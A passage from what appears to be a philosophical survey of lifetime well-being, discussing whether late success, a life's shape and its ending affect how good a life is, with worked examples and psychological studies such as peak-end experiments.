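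So, on Bykvist's view, the late-payoff life has to be one that a person strongly favours while leading it, and it is not enough that they would choose it every time. If, year after year, Emil favours a life spent completing the dictionary more strongly than he would have favoured a life like Nora's while leading that one, then his life is better for him, and the late date of his success does not count against it. This assumes that we can compare the strength of one possible self's attitude with that of another's. Bykvist thinks we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that one person loves their partner more than another does.

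### One person as many selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self is in charge for the moment and decides for all of them. It uses its own beliefs about what will happen, but it values each outcome at a weighted average of the values the different selves place on it.

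One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, must choose between training for the police and working in conservation. She values making her own decisions, so police work would frustrate her now. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and that as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation does today. Suppose, using invented numbers, that conservation scores 7 by her present values, which it would leave unchanged, while police work scores 3 by her present values and 7.5 by the values it would give her. If her present and future selves have equal weight, police work averages 5.25, less than conservation's 7. Its average is higher than conservation's only if her future self has more than about 89 per cent of the weight.

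Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely the selves are connected. A past or future self may deserve more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, if the two share memories, beliefs and ways of thinking, or if they have similar values. So the more joining the police would change Aneri, the less weight her future self gets in her decision whether to join.

That may be a sensible way to make decisions, but we can't use it to judge how good a life was. The weights depend on which self is deciding, so Aneri at twenty and Aneri at fifty could give the same career different scores, much as discounting gave L different values from its beginning and its end. But Pettigrew agrees with Bykvist about regret. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is wondering whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't bothered,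 but if she doesn't, she will wish she had. Pettigrew sets both regrets aside. When he considers her future, he compares how she would value having written the book if she wrote it with how she would value not having written it if she didn't.

### A pill that replaces a person's attachments

If the value of a life depends only on how well it satisfies the preferences of the person living it, people could improve their lives by acquiring preferences that are easier to satisfy. Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to his friends, to philosophy and to mountain biking. A pill would instantly remove these desires and leave him wanting only such things as television and mindless work, and his lifetime satisfaction would rise. In a less bleak version, he would want only to learn about the world, so he would leave Sam and his friends and happily spend his days reading about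 science.

On a summative theory, the pill is better for him if the new satisfactions outweigh the frustration of his old desires. A global theory alone doesn't settle which life is better for him, since he would prefer his old life if he didn't take the pill and his new life if he did. On Bykvist's rule, he should take the pill if he would favour the new life more strongly than he would have gone on favouring the old one. Rawls objected that views like these make us "bare persons", who are ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for greater satisfaction.

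Heathwood accepts that such a life would be better but says he would turn it down anyway. In his version, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. Heathwood thinks you can refuse without being irrational, because it may be rational not to choose what is best for yourself. But many people who refused would say that losing the people they love would be bad *for them*, and Heathwood's view implies that they are wrong.

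We could instead judge both lives by the person's present preferences, as Sidgwick's formula does. Dorsey's example is Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can pass the final tests, or take a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot. According to *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World*, she will have what she wants either way for the rest of her life, so a simple total of satisfied preferences gives her no more reason to go into space than to take the pill. Her present preference to be an astronaut does give her more reason to go into space. But once she has taken the pill, she prefers to be a pilot, and the same formula favours the life she has.

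Bricker looks to personal identity for an answer. He considers a complacency pill that makes people completely satisfied with whatever happens to them, and doubts that the contented person it produced would still be him. He suggests that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death. He also suspects that identity comes in degrees. The satisfaction that follows a pill might then count for less the more the pill changes the person, and taking it would be good for them only if the gain outweighed the loss of identity.

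This seems right for a pill that removes everything Arneson cares about, but it doesn't cover milder pills. People who fall out of love are still the same people. A pill that removed only Arneson's love for Sam, and left his memory, intelligence and temperament intact, would change little of his identity, yet it may still seem bad for him even if he would be more satisfied afterwards. Anyone who thinks it is bad for him has to deny that satisfying new preferences can always make up for destroying old ones. That principle would also affect what we say about creating new people.

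## Whether the order of good and bad times matters

Given the same good and bad years, many people would rather have the bad ones first. On the additive view, the order makes no difference in itself, because the value of a life with *n* periods is

lifetime welfare = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where w₁ is the person's welfare in the first period, w₂ their welfare in the second, and so on. An example from Larry Temkin, which Dorsey quotes in *The Significance of a Life’s Shape* (2015), has five periods of twenty years. One life goes through the levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another goes through the same levels in reverse, so both come to 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, it would come to 252 and count as the better of the two.

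In *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Raibley lists three commitments that usually come with this formula: momentary welfare is more basic than welfare over a longer period, how well off someone is at a time depends only on what is true of that time, and the order of the times makes no difference when we combine them. Philosophers call a theory *atomist* if it has all three commitments and *holist* if it rejects at least one. Concurrentism fits atomism because a preference and its object must overlap for anyone to benefit. The time-of-desire view does not, because it implies that a later event can determine how well off someone was earlier.

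### Two lives with the same total

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and, after years of setbacks, ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. Each period of one life matches a period of equal welfare in the other. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. His argument requires only that this judgment be reasonable, because the additive view rules it out from the start.

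Defenders of the additive view suspect that people who prefer the improving life aren't imagining two lives with equal totals. These people may assume that adults feel success and misery more intensely than children do. Raibley mentions another suggestion, that people confuse a life that makes a good story with a life that is good to live. Velleman doubts the first explanation, because people who prefer the improving life say that getting better is better than getting worse, not that old age is more intense than youth.

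He also argues that if welfare added up, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank. Yet nobody who has read the first chapters of a biography, he says, thinks that its subject is already fifteen years ahead, or that those years limit how well the life can turn out. This argument is less persuasive. A bad childhood does lower the highest total a person can reach, but with sixty years to go, the person's total is still so far below that limit that a reader would hardly notice it.

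### Redeeming the bad years

In Velleman's best-known example, you spend ten unhappy years in a marriage and are contented afterwards. In one version you divorce and soon remarry happily. In the other you stay, the relationship matures, and you come to see the hard years as the foundation of your happiness. Each day of one version is exactly as good as the matching day of the other. Velleman still thinks the version without the divorce may be the better life, because the later happiness redeems the bad decade instead of merely following it. The bad years were no easier to live through, but their different place in the story of your life changes how much they take away from its value.

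He makes the same point about a politician whose years of toil end either in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement. Even if both leave the politician equally well off from then on, only the victory shows that the toil was a good investment. Similarly, people think it important to learn from their misfortunes. If only totals mattered, learning from a personal tragedy would be no more important than learning from a book.

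A preference theorist can explain the marriage example more simply. You wanted your first marriage to work, and you get what you wanted only if you stay. To block this explanation, Velleman supposes that throughout the ten bad years you also wished, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now satisfies one old wish and frustrates the other, but Velleman still leans towards the ending in which your efforts pay off. He concludes that the value lies in a story of efforts rewarded, and that satisfying an old wish matters only as part of such a story.

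But you may have other wishes besides those two. Most people who work at something for ten years also want the work not to go to waste, and the marriage that lasts satisfies that wish better. If we suppose that you lack this wish too, it is much less clear that the divorce leaves you worse off.

The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) distinguishes three claims: that the shape of a life affects its value, that the relevant relations between its parts are narrative ones, and that the value of these relations can't be reduced to the value of anything else. Preference theorists can accept the first two claims and reject the third by saying that such relations are good for people because people want them.

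Dorsey thinks this is not enough. Dorsey compares O. J. Simpson, who went from football fame to prison, with an invented J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. Dorsey thinks the downfall and the turnaround would affect how good the two lives are even if neither person had any attitude to the overall direction of their life. But in the example, Nospmis can still want to get out of prison, succeed as a coach and even redeem her early mistakes. A preference theorist can count all of these desires, and the wish to redeem one's mistakes is a wish about how one part of a life relates to another. Dorsey has removed only the wish for an upward slope, which few people have in that form.

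Velleman also claims that people have two separate sets of interests, one in being well off at particular times and one in having a good life. Preference theorists will find this claim harder to accommodate. He thinks there may be bad turns in a life's story that no amount of momentary welfare can make up for, and he sees some wisdom in Solon's refusal to call King Croesus happy before knowing how his life would end. But if welfare is a sum of preference strengths, enough small satisfactions outweigh any single frustration. A preference theorist who agrees with Solon has to give up the sum, perhaps by asking only which whole life the person would prefer.

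### Whether improvement is good in itself

Michael Slote explains the preference for late success without appealing to stories. He compares a politician who gains power late in life, after years without it, with one who holds the same office when young and then loses it for good. The first seems more fortunate, and Slote suggests that goods may count for more when they come later. If we multiply the successive levels in Temkin's lives by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the rising life totals 270 and the falling one 230.

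Velleman replies by imagining a politician who knows nothing else about his life and must choose whether to have ten successful years in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would not care much. He would care if he learned that the early success came before a collapse and the late one after a long climb, but he would then be choosing based on how the success fits into the story of his life rather than on when it happens.

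Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm think the change itself matters. Glasgow says that when someone loses a loved one, the loved one's absence and the grief are bad for them, and so is becoming worse off than they were. Becoming better off is good in the same way. A life that improves therefore contains an extra good, and one that gets worse contains an extra evil, whatever caused the change. Kamm agrees with Velleman about which of the two lives is better but denies that redemption explains why, since she thinks an incline is better than a decline even when both contain the same amount of redemption.

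Dorsey offers several cases in which it seems not to matter whether things get better or worse over time. One compares two weekends. In the first, you have a wonderful Friday evening, drink too much, and feel terrible on Saturday and slightly better on Sunday. In the second, you are ill on Friday from the night before, recover slightly on Saturday, and have the wonderful evening on Sunday. Looking only at Friday to Sunday, Dorsey sees no reason to prefer the improving weekend. In another case, two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that give them bare sensory pleasure, which gradually increases for one and decreases for the other. It is hard to see why the order should matter to either. Nor does it seem to matter if one of two consistently successful people enjoys a weekly glass of wine slightly more each year and the other slightly less.

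The example of the weekends does not settle much. Fletcher notes in *All's Well That Ends Well* (2025) that Glasgow accepts that an improving year can be better than a declining one, and can say the same of a weekend if the difference is small. The machines are a better test because the change in pleasure is large and lasts a lifetime. Even so, people who feel that the direction of change matters with the machines too have no obvious reason to change their minds.

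Fletcher's own objection is that people can make a life improve by making its beginning worse. If improvement is good in itself, parents who could raise their child in Nice Town would have some reason to choose Underwhelming Town instead, so that the child's life would improve after leaving home. Young adults would have some reason to leave parties early and read duller books. Similarly, if you had no memory of the first half of your life, an investigator might tell you the "good news" that it was horrible. Fletcher thinks you would have no reason to be glad, not even a reason that is outweighed by the misery.

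Glasgow suggests that the value of a change is always smaller than the difference in welfare between the first moment and the last, so spoiling the beginning loses more welfare than the improvement adds. Fletcher finds this ad hoc, and thinks it makes the shape so unimportant that the slightest loss of welfare would outweigh it. Whether it does depends on how long a moment is. Suppose an improvement is worth half the difference between the first moment and the last. If the moments are Temkin's twenty-year periods, the rising life gains 40, for a total of 290, and is better than a steady life at level 57. If the moments are years, the rising life's total is 5,000 and it still gains only 40, so a steady life at level 51 is better. If they are seconds, the gain is negligible. Glasgow's limit protects the child in Underwhelming Town, but if moments are short, improvement matters little except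 as a tie-breaker.

If the direction of a life matters, other features of its shape might matter too. Raibley cites John Broome's suggestions that an even life might be better than one that goes up and down, and that perhaps only the highest peak matters. The first suggestion would favor Nora's life, which is more even than Emil's, and the second would favor Emil's, which has the higher peak.

### Projects that succeed

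On Dorsey's *relational view*, the upward slope matters only as a sign of something valuable, because lives that improve tend to contain long-term projects that succeeded. For example, taking up tennis, practising, entering tournaments and winning them form a single project, and each event matters more because of its place in that project. The weekend and the glass of wine lack this value because no project depends on which day the hangover falls or how the wine tastes from year to year.

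A good project can also peak early. Jack McKeon managed minor-league and then major-league baseball teams for decades before winning the World Series in his seventies. John Riggins had his greatest moment in American football at thirty-three, in the Super Bowl, and later became a sports broadcaster. Each had the career that his sport allows, and Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life merely because its high point came later.

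On the relational view, success isn't worth less for coming early, and Emil gains nothing merely from finishing his dictionary at seventy. He gains because forty years of work led to it. Nora's life contains far less of this value, because her week at the coast and her crop of tomatoes are worth having but don't form part of anything larger together. The relational view therefore gives a reason to prefer Emil's life that doesn't depend on how strong his wish was or how long it lasted. That reason is a poor one for someone who would rather have a good holiday than a unifying project, and a preference theorist may want to count projects only for those who care about them.

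### Effort and sacrifice

If success matters partly because of what came before it, we need to know which part of the past makes the difference. *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (Portmore 2007) begins by distinguishing achievements from windfalls. If you start a company to get rich, the company fails, and an uncle then leaves you millions, you have what you were aiming at but have not achieved it. On a plain preference theory, the inheritance satisfies your wish to be rich just as well as a successful company would have. People who think achievement adds to welfare disagree, and they have several accounts of what makes one achievement worth more than another.

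Simon Keller holds that the more productive effort someone puts into reaching a goal, the more reaching it benefits them. Portmore agrees that investment matters and supports this with an example of three people who badly want the same thing. Abe can get it by pressing a button on his TV remote once. Bert has to hold the button down for an hour a day for a year. Carl has to do the same with a stiffer button that gives him more aches. Portmore thinks that Carl has the most to gain from success and Abe the least, even though they want it equally and none of the tasks is difficult.

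But Portmore denies that effort is the right measure. Suppose you would enjoy and profit from the complete works of Hemingway and Tolstoy equally, but Hemingway's come in more volumes and would take more trips to the library. Keller's principle implies that you have a reason to choose Hemingway. It also implies that you have a reason to do a set of simple sums on paper instead of with a calculator, though the only difference is that this is more tedious. Keller accepts that we do best to set ourselves goals that take as much effort as possible, provided we achieve them. Portmore suspects that this sounds plausible only because effort often goes with difficulty, which may well add value. Counting two jars of marbles with a push-button counter takes twice the effort of counting one, but it is no harder.

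Portmore thinks that what matters is how much people have given up. He defends the view that it is good for us in itself when our sacrifices turn out not to have been in vain. He defines a sacrifice as a choice that a person knows will reduce their own welfare, made in order to make something they want more likely. A lonely man who meets the love of his life in the emergency room after a dog bite has made no sacrifice, because he did not choose to be bitten in order to find love. The extra trips to the library are no reason to choose Hemingway, since nobody needs to make a sacrifice merely in order to redeem it.

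Raibley points out that the success of a sacrifice cannot fully make up for the loss, because if it did, the person would not have been worse off and there would have been no sacrifice. The awkward result is that only a struggle that was bad for the person on balance can have the extra value. Suppose that Emil's forty years of work and the finished dictionary made his life better overall than any other he could have led. Then by this definition he made no sacrifice for his success to redeem, however many evenings he spent alone in the archive.

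Portmore also uses the view to defend honouring *sunk costs*, which means treating what one has already put into a project as a reason to continue it. Economists usually call this a mistake, since nobody can get back what they have put in. But if finishing the project keeps that earlier effort from having been in vain, the past does affect what is good for the person now. Suppose Emil is sixty, with the dictionary half done and a pleasant retirement on offer. He would have a reason to carry on that someone thinking of starting the same work at sixty would not have.

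A preference theorist can explain part of this by looking at exactly what people want. Someone who wants to climb Everest does not want a helicopter to put them on the summit, and someone who wants to write a novel would not be satisfied if a ghostwriter produced it. For such people, a windfall does not satisfy the preference. But Carl and Abe want the same thing equally strongly, so a preference theorist cannot easily say that Carl gains more. Perhaps Carl's year of pressing the button made him want success more, or gave him a new wish not to have wasted the year. But if it did neither, a preference theorist has to say that the two gain equally.

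### Keeping the sum

None of this refutes the additive view if the relations between events can affect how well off a person is at each moment. As Raibley explains, A. C. Ewing distinguished two ways in which combining parts might produce more value than we would expect from the parts alone. The combination may add value while each part keeps its own, or it may change the value of the parts. Velleman takes the first option, so he denies that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare at each moment. Dorsey can keep the additive view because he takes the second, on which the relations between events change the welfare at each moment that goes into the sum.

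Dorsey's main example is the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best player in American college football. If someone wandered into a theatre full of college athletes and happened to win it, the moment might be good, but surely not as good as for a player who had worked for years to deserve it. If that is right, the past can affect how good a moment is. Dorsey thinks the future can too. O. J. Simpson won the trophy in 1968 and was later disgraced. On Dorsey's view, the win did him less good at the time than an identical win followed by lasting success would have done.

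With Temkin's numbers, we might raise each period of the rising life by 8 because it belongs to a story of success, and lower each period of the falling life by 8. The rising life then has levels of 18, 38, 58, 78 and 98, which total 290, and the falling life has levels of 82, 62, 42, 22 and 2, which total 210. One life still rises and the other still falls, but the additive view now ranks the rising life higher. Velleman could reach the same ranking by leaving the levels alone and adjusting the total at the end. Dorsey concludes that the shape of a life gives us no reason to accept or reject the additive view, and that we have to judge it on other grounds.

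Brown replies in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* that Dorsey needs a stronger claim to defend the additive view, namely that relations between events matter only through their effect on momentary welfare. Even if these relations can affect momentary welfare, they might also add to the value of the life directly, and the sum of momentary welfare would then leave something out. Brown has two objections to the stronger claim.

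The first problem is that later events would have to change how well off a person was earlier. The success of a struggle is supposed to make up for some of its badness, so if events affect lifetime welfare only by changing momentary welfare, the years of struggle must have been better than they would have been had the struggle failed. Suppose that a year after winning a trophy, an athlete behaves so insufferably at an anniversary party that all their friends desert them. The moment of winning might then have been far less good for the athlete than it appeared. Brown finds this hard to believe, partly because it would mean that people could never know how well they were doing until their lives were over. Velleman had similarly argued that we don't say a person who dies in the middle of their work fared worse and worse towards the end merely because they kept acquiring ambitions that death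 would frustrate.

This objection does not trouble preference theorists who hold the time-of-desire view, because they already accept such effects. Brown sets this defence aside because he thinks it would be a serious drawback if only preference theories could allow them. That is a fair complaint about a general theory of welfare, but it has no force against someone who is already a preference theorist. Concurrentists, by contrast, can accept only half of what Dorsey wants. They can say that the years of effort make the eventual success more valuable, since the effort is over by then, but they cannot say that the success improves the years of effort.

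Brown's second objection is that, if Dorsey's proposal is right, the example that made people care about shape doesn't show that shape matters. Temkin's two lives both total 250. If those numbers leave out the relations between events, we have to correct them to something like 290 and 210. The totals are then unequal, so there is no puzzle about why one life is better. If the numbers already include the relations, the additive view implies that the two lives are equally good.

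We could say that the lives have equal totals only before the correction. Brown allows this, but argues that we could then no longer use the example to support Dorsey's view, since describing it this way already assumes that the view is true. He seems to be right. But the relational view has other support, because neither the comparison between the deserving winner and the accidental one nor the comparison between McKeon and Riggins involves totals.

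### Looking back and looking forward

In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman (2022) try to treat lifetime well-being as the sum of well-being at each moment, without letting later events change how well off someone was earlier. They divide well-being at a moment into three components. The *discrete* component covers whatever is good or bad about the moment taken alone, such as pleasure. The *retrospective* component is the value the moment has in light of the person's past, whether or not the person is thinking about it. The *expectational* component depends on what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, and not on what will actually happen.

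Hersch and Weltman give the example of someone who wins a Nobel Prize but gets little pleasure from it. The winner might be anxious beforehand, numb on the day and too modest to dwell on it afterwards. Hersch and Weltman can still count the prize as a large benefit, because each later day of the person's life has the prize and the work behind it in its past. In the same way, each contented day in the marriage that survived can be worth more than the matching day in the second marriage, because of what the couple have been through. Their account is compatible with different theories of welfare. A hedonist can leave the retrospective and expectational components empty, while a preference theorist could use them for wishes about the past and the future.

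Brown's first objection does not apply to this proposal, because nothing in it depends on what happens later. But if a success adds value to every day that comes after it, an early success adds more than a late one. A laureate who wins at forty and lives to ninety receives the retrospective value for fifty years, while Emil receives his for a month. The proposal therefore makes early success better, so it cannot explain why late success seems better. To avoid this, Hersch and Weltman could fix the total retrospective value of an achievement and divide it among the remaining days. But each day would then be worth more to a person who was about to die, which was also a problem for the fixed-total rule.

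The expectational component has the opposite effect for failures. Emil's working years gain value while he has good reason to expect success, and they keep that value even if the dictionary never appears. Some people will find this consoling, but it is hard to reconcile with the thought that failure makes the years of effort worse, unless the regret and wasted work that follow have enough negative value to offset the gain.

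### Whether the end counts for more

Temkin's lives differ in their endings as well as their direction, and Fletcher proposes that the endings explain our reaction to them. On his view, welfare at the end of life contributes more to lifetime welfare than the same level at any other point. Making earlier years worse doesn't improve the ending, so the view gives parents no reason to move to Underwhelming Town. It also applies to children with life-limiting conditions, who die too young to complete any long project. Fletcher thinks it is still better for welfare to rise than to fall over a short life.

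He supports the view with choices about pain. Suppose you have to decide when in your life, or a loved one's, an episode of excruciating pain will occur, and you will immediately forget having decided. He thinks most people would not choose the last moments, even though pain then has no after-effects. If two strangers are in equal pain and you have one dose of painkiller, the fact that one is dying seems enough to break the tie. He also compares lives with novels, which a bad ending spoils more than a bad chapter in the middle. The comparison gives him a reply to Dorsey's weekends, because we attach special importance to the end of a novel but not to the end of every chapter.

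A preference theorist can explain many of these reactions, since people want to die peacefully and want the same for those they love. This does not explain Fletcher's example of two vets. One vaccinates dogs painfully but puts them down painlessly, and the other does the reverse. The dogs forget the vaccination at once. Fletcher thinks that an owner has some reason to choose the vet who gives a painless death. A dog has no wishes about how its life should end, so on a preference theory the two treatments are equally bad for it, and any difference between them depends on what the owner wants.

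The view's main difficulty is the length of the end. Fletcher thinks it may be as short as the last few hours of conscious life. Those hours would then need an enormous weight to explain why Temkin's rising life seems clearly better. Suppose the end is the last ten hours, spent at level 90 in one life and level 10 in the other. For this difference to matter as much as one extra level of welfare throughout a hundred years, each of those hours would have to count about 1,100 times as much as an ordinary hour. Such a weight would make it worth giving up years of happiness for one good final evening. With a much smaller weight, endings would only break ties, a position Fletcher calls ad hoc. If the end were the last year, a weight of 2.25 would be enough, but he thinks even weeks or months are too long.

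He accepts that, on his view, dying sooner at a higher level of welfare can be better for someone than living on at a lower level that is still good. He also allows that endings and shapes might both matter. That seems more plausible than the view that endings matter but shapes don't, since the contented retirement in Velleman's improving life lasts much longer than a few hours, and most people would still prefer the improving life if both lives ended in the same kind of death.

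### Doubts about the question

Campbell (2015), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, denies that the shape of a life could be good for someone without being good for them at any particular time. He distinguishes a sense of "shape" in which it can be good or bad for us at particular moments from one in which it cannot be good or bad for us at all. If he is right, anyone who thinks that a redeemed struggle is better than a wasted one should be able to say when the redemption makes the person better off. Dorsey and concurrentists can try to do so. Velleman has to reject the demand, because on his view the benefit belongs to the life as a whole.

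Bramble denies that momentary welfare exists, because he thinks that only lifetime welfare matters in its own right and that no theory of momentary welfare is credible. If he is right, there are no momentary levels of welfare for Temkin to reverse or for Dorsey to adjust. A life in which someone toils and then succeeds may still be better than one in which they succeed and then toil, but we would have to judge the lives directly. Bramble thus avoids the dispute between Dorsey and Brown.

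### Three endings for Emil's work

The theories differ most sharply over lives that share a long struggle but end differently. Suppose that Emil's forty years of work contain 40 units of momentary welfare, and that those years would have contained 80 without the project. He wants the language to have a full dictionary, whoever writes it. In the first version of his life, he finishes the dictionary in his last month, which adds 30 units. In the second, he dies with it unfinished and nobody completes it. In the third, his notes prove useless, but in his final month someone finds and prints a complete dictionary that a missionary compiled a century earlier, which also adds 30 units. The table makes no deduction for the frustrated wish in the second version.

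| What matters | Emil succeeds | Emil fails | The dictionary turns up by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Improvement in itself | 70 plus a bonus for the rise | 40 | 70 plus the same bonus |
| The story, beyond the sum | Success redeems the hard years | The effort goes to waste | The windfall makes the effort superfluous |
| Successful projects, within the sum | The working years and the last month are worth more | The working years are worth less | The last month is worth less than if he had succeeded |
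| Redeemed sacrifice | Between 70 and 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Productive effort | 70 plus a bonus for forty years' effort | 40 | 70 |
| Past and expectations, within the sum | The work behind it raises the value of the last month | The years of reasonable hope keep their value | The last month gains less from the past |
| The ending | The good last hours count extra | The last hours count extra, whatever they are like | The same as if he had succeeded |

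Portmore's view gives a range because success cannot make up the whole difference between 70 and the 80 that Emil could have had. Portmore allows that events other than achievements can redeem a sacrifice, but a manuscript that is in no way due to Emil's work hardly keeps that work from having been in vain.

Success is better for Emil than failure on all of these views, as long as it doesn't make his last hours worse. The views differ on whether luck can do him as much good as his own work. On those that count only the sum, the improvement or the ending, the missionary's manuscript is as good for Emil as his own dictionary would have been. On the others, he loses something. A preference theorist can agree that he does in the original example, where he wanted to *write* the dictionary, because the manuscript leaves that wish frustrated. But if he only ever wanted the language to have a dictionary,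 and has no further wish about his wasted years, a preference theorist has to say that the manuscript was as good for him as finishing his own.

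## How people judge lives with frequent or late rewards

Velleman, Dorsey and Fletcher all appeal to what readers think when they compare two lives. Psychologists and economists have asked students, museum visitors and online volunteers to make similar comparisons, and their results affect how much we should trust our own reactions to Nora and Emil.

### Rating the lives of strangers

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) report three studies in which people rated how desirable various lives were. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that went on for some further, mildly pleasant years. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at twenty-four. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some years that were still bad, but less so. This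 is called the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps. People gave heavy weight to how a life ended and neglected how long it lasted.

On the additive view, both effects are mistakes. Adding five years at level 4 to a happy life of forty years at level 9 raises the total from 360 to 380 but lowers the average from 9 to about 8.4. If the levels are −9 and −4, the added years make the total worse but improve the average. People who judge lives by something like an average will therefore show both effects.

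In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) asked 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate eighteen short life stories from 0 to 100, varying what happened after the person's death. In one story, Alex discovers a drug at thirty-five that cures a painful disease, and people praise him until he dies at seventy-five. In another version, people learn after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects. In a different story, Jose, a political activist, goes to prison as a traitor at thirty-five and dies there at seventy-five. In another version, his country comes to regard him as a hero after his death.

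| Life | How good the life is | Total happiness in it |
|---|---|---|
| Alex, story ends at his death | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| Alex, drug later proves harmful | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| Jose, story ends at his death | 24.6 | 30.0 |
| Jose, later a national hero | 46.1 | 38.8 |

Many preference theorists can accept the first column. Alex presumably wanted his drug to do more good than harm, and on the time-of-desire view the birth defects frustrate that wish even though he never learns of them. The second column is harder to defend, because nothing that happens after Alex's death can change how happy he was. Rozin and Stellar suggest that one bad fact about a life may lower every rating people give it, or that the students couldn't set aside what they knew and Alex didn't. Some students may also have taken "happiness" to mean something other than the sum of what Alex felt. If the first suggestion is right,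 the same effect probably influenced the ratings of how good the lives were. But those ratings moved about twice as far, so an effect of the same size would not explain the whole change.

Rozin and Stellar also tested the idea that people confuse a good life with a good story. Another 38 students rated how engaging each life would be as a book or film. Across the stories, these ratings had almost no correlation with how good the lives seemed (0.06). The most engaging story was about Jose, who becomes a hero, although his life was rated one of the worst. The least engaging was about Jerry, who works hard, raises two children in a small town and spends much of his free time fly-fishing. His life was rated second best. Among stories with good endings, and among those with bad endings, the more engaging ones tended to be about lives rated better, but there were too few stories for these correlations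 to be statistically significant.

Jerry's life resembles Nora's, and people judged it favorably. But the study includes no life like Emil's, because Alex succeeds at thirty-five and has forty years to enjoy the success.

### Remembering pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on endings, in which 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The students expected a third trial, and when they had to choose which of the first two to repeat, 22 chose the long one.

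The students turned a dial during each trial to show how much discomfort they felt. Their discomfort was about the same in the first sixty seconds of both trials. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Most of the original students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which cannot be right because it included all the pain of the short trial and more. Yet only six of them thought it had been shorter.

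Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by a *peak-end* pattern. People judge an unpleasant episode roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it went on. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people saw discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The average of the worst and last ratings is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second, even though the second includes five more minutes of discomfort.

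The pattern also appeared when people judged their own experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people short films, some pleasant and some disgusting, and found that making a film three times as long had no separate effect on their overall ratings. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but the length had no significant effect on how bad they later said the procedure was.

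People can also remember good periods differently from how they felt at the time. Wirtz, Chiu, Diener and colleagues collected daily reports from European and Asian Americans for a week and found no difference between the groups' averages. At the end of the week, the European Americans rated it higher than the Asian Americans did, and higher than the average of their own daily reports.

People who follow the peak-end pattern would strongly favour a late-payoff life. If we treat the strength of a satisfied preference as how good the moment of satisfaction is, the best and last moments of L both score 30, while those of F both score 3. Neither the number of rewards in F nor the decades of waiting in L would affect the judgement. Anyone who immediately feels that Emil's life was better than Nora's may be comparing the day his dictionary appeared with one of her good weeks at the coast.

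### Choosing what comes first

People also favour good endings when they are planning ahead rather than remembering. A study by Loewenstein and Sicherman asked people to compare jobs that differed only in how the salary changed over five years. In one job it rose from $23,000 to $27,000, and in another it fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Of the participants, 83 per cent preferred the rising salary, even though the falling one paid more money sooner.

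Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found that this preference depends on whether people think of their choice as a sequence. They asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Among the 82 who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, 57 per cent put the Greek one first. The same happened when the other dinner was a meal at home, which most people would have eaten anyway.

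The interval between events also affects whether people prefer to have the better one last. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors in Chicago to plan two weekend trips, one to see friends and one to see an irritating aunt who cooks badly. When the trips were on consecutive weekends, 90 per cent chose to see the aunt first, but only 52 per cent did when the trips were six months apart. If the preference for improvement weakens over six months, it may not extend over forty years, unless people think of a life as a single sequence.

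Loewenstein and Prelec also tested the additive view directly. They asked 51 museum visitors to choose between two plans for five Saturday nights, all at home except for one French dinner, and 88 per cent preferred to have the dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 51 per cent preferred to have the French dinner on the first. If a plan's value is the sum of the values of its evenings, the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both plans and cannot affect which is better, even if later evenings count for less. The result therefore conflicts with the condition Nebel calls Independence.

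Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people want things to improve but also want good things spread out. They propose a formula that combines the two wishes. For each period, we take what the person would have received by then if the total had come in equal instalments, and subtract what they have received. The sum of these gaps, *I*, measures improvement, and is positive if the good things tend to come late. The sum of the sizes of the gaps, ignoring minus signs, is *U*, which measures unevenness. Then

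value = total + *b* × *I* − *c* × *U*

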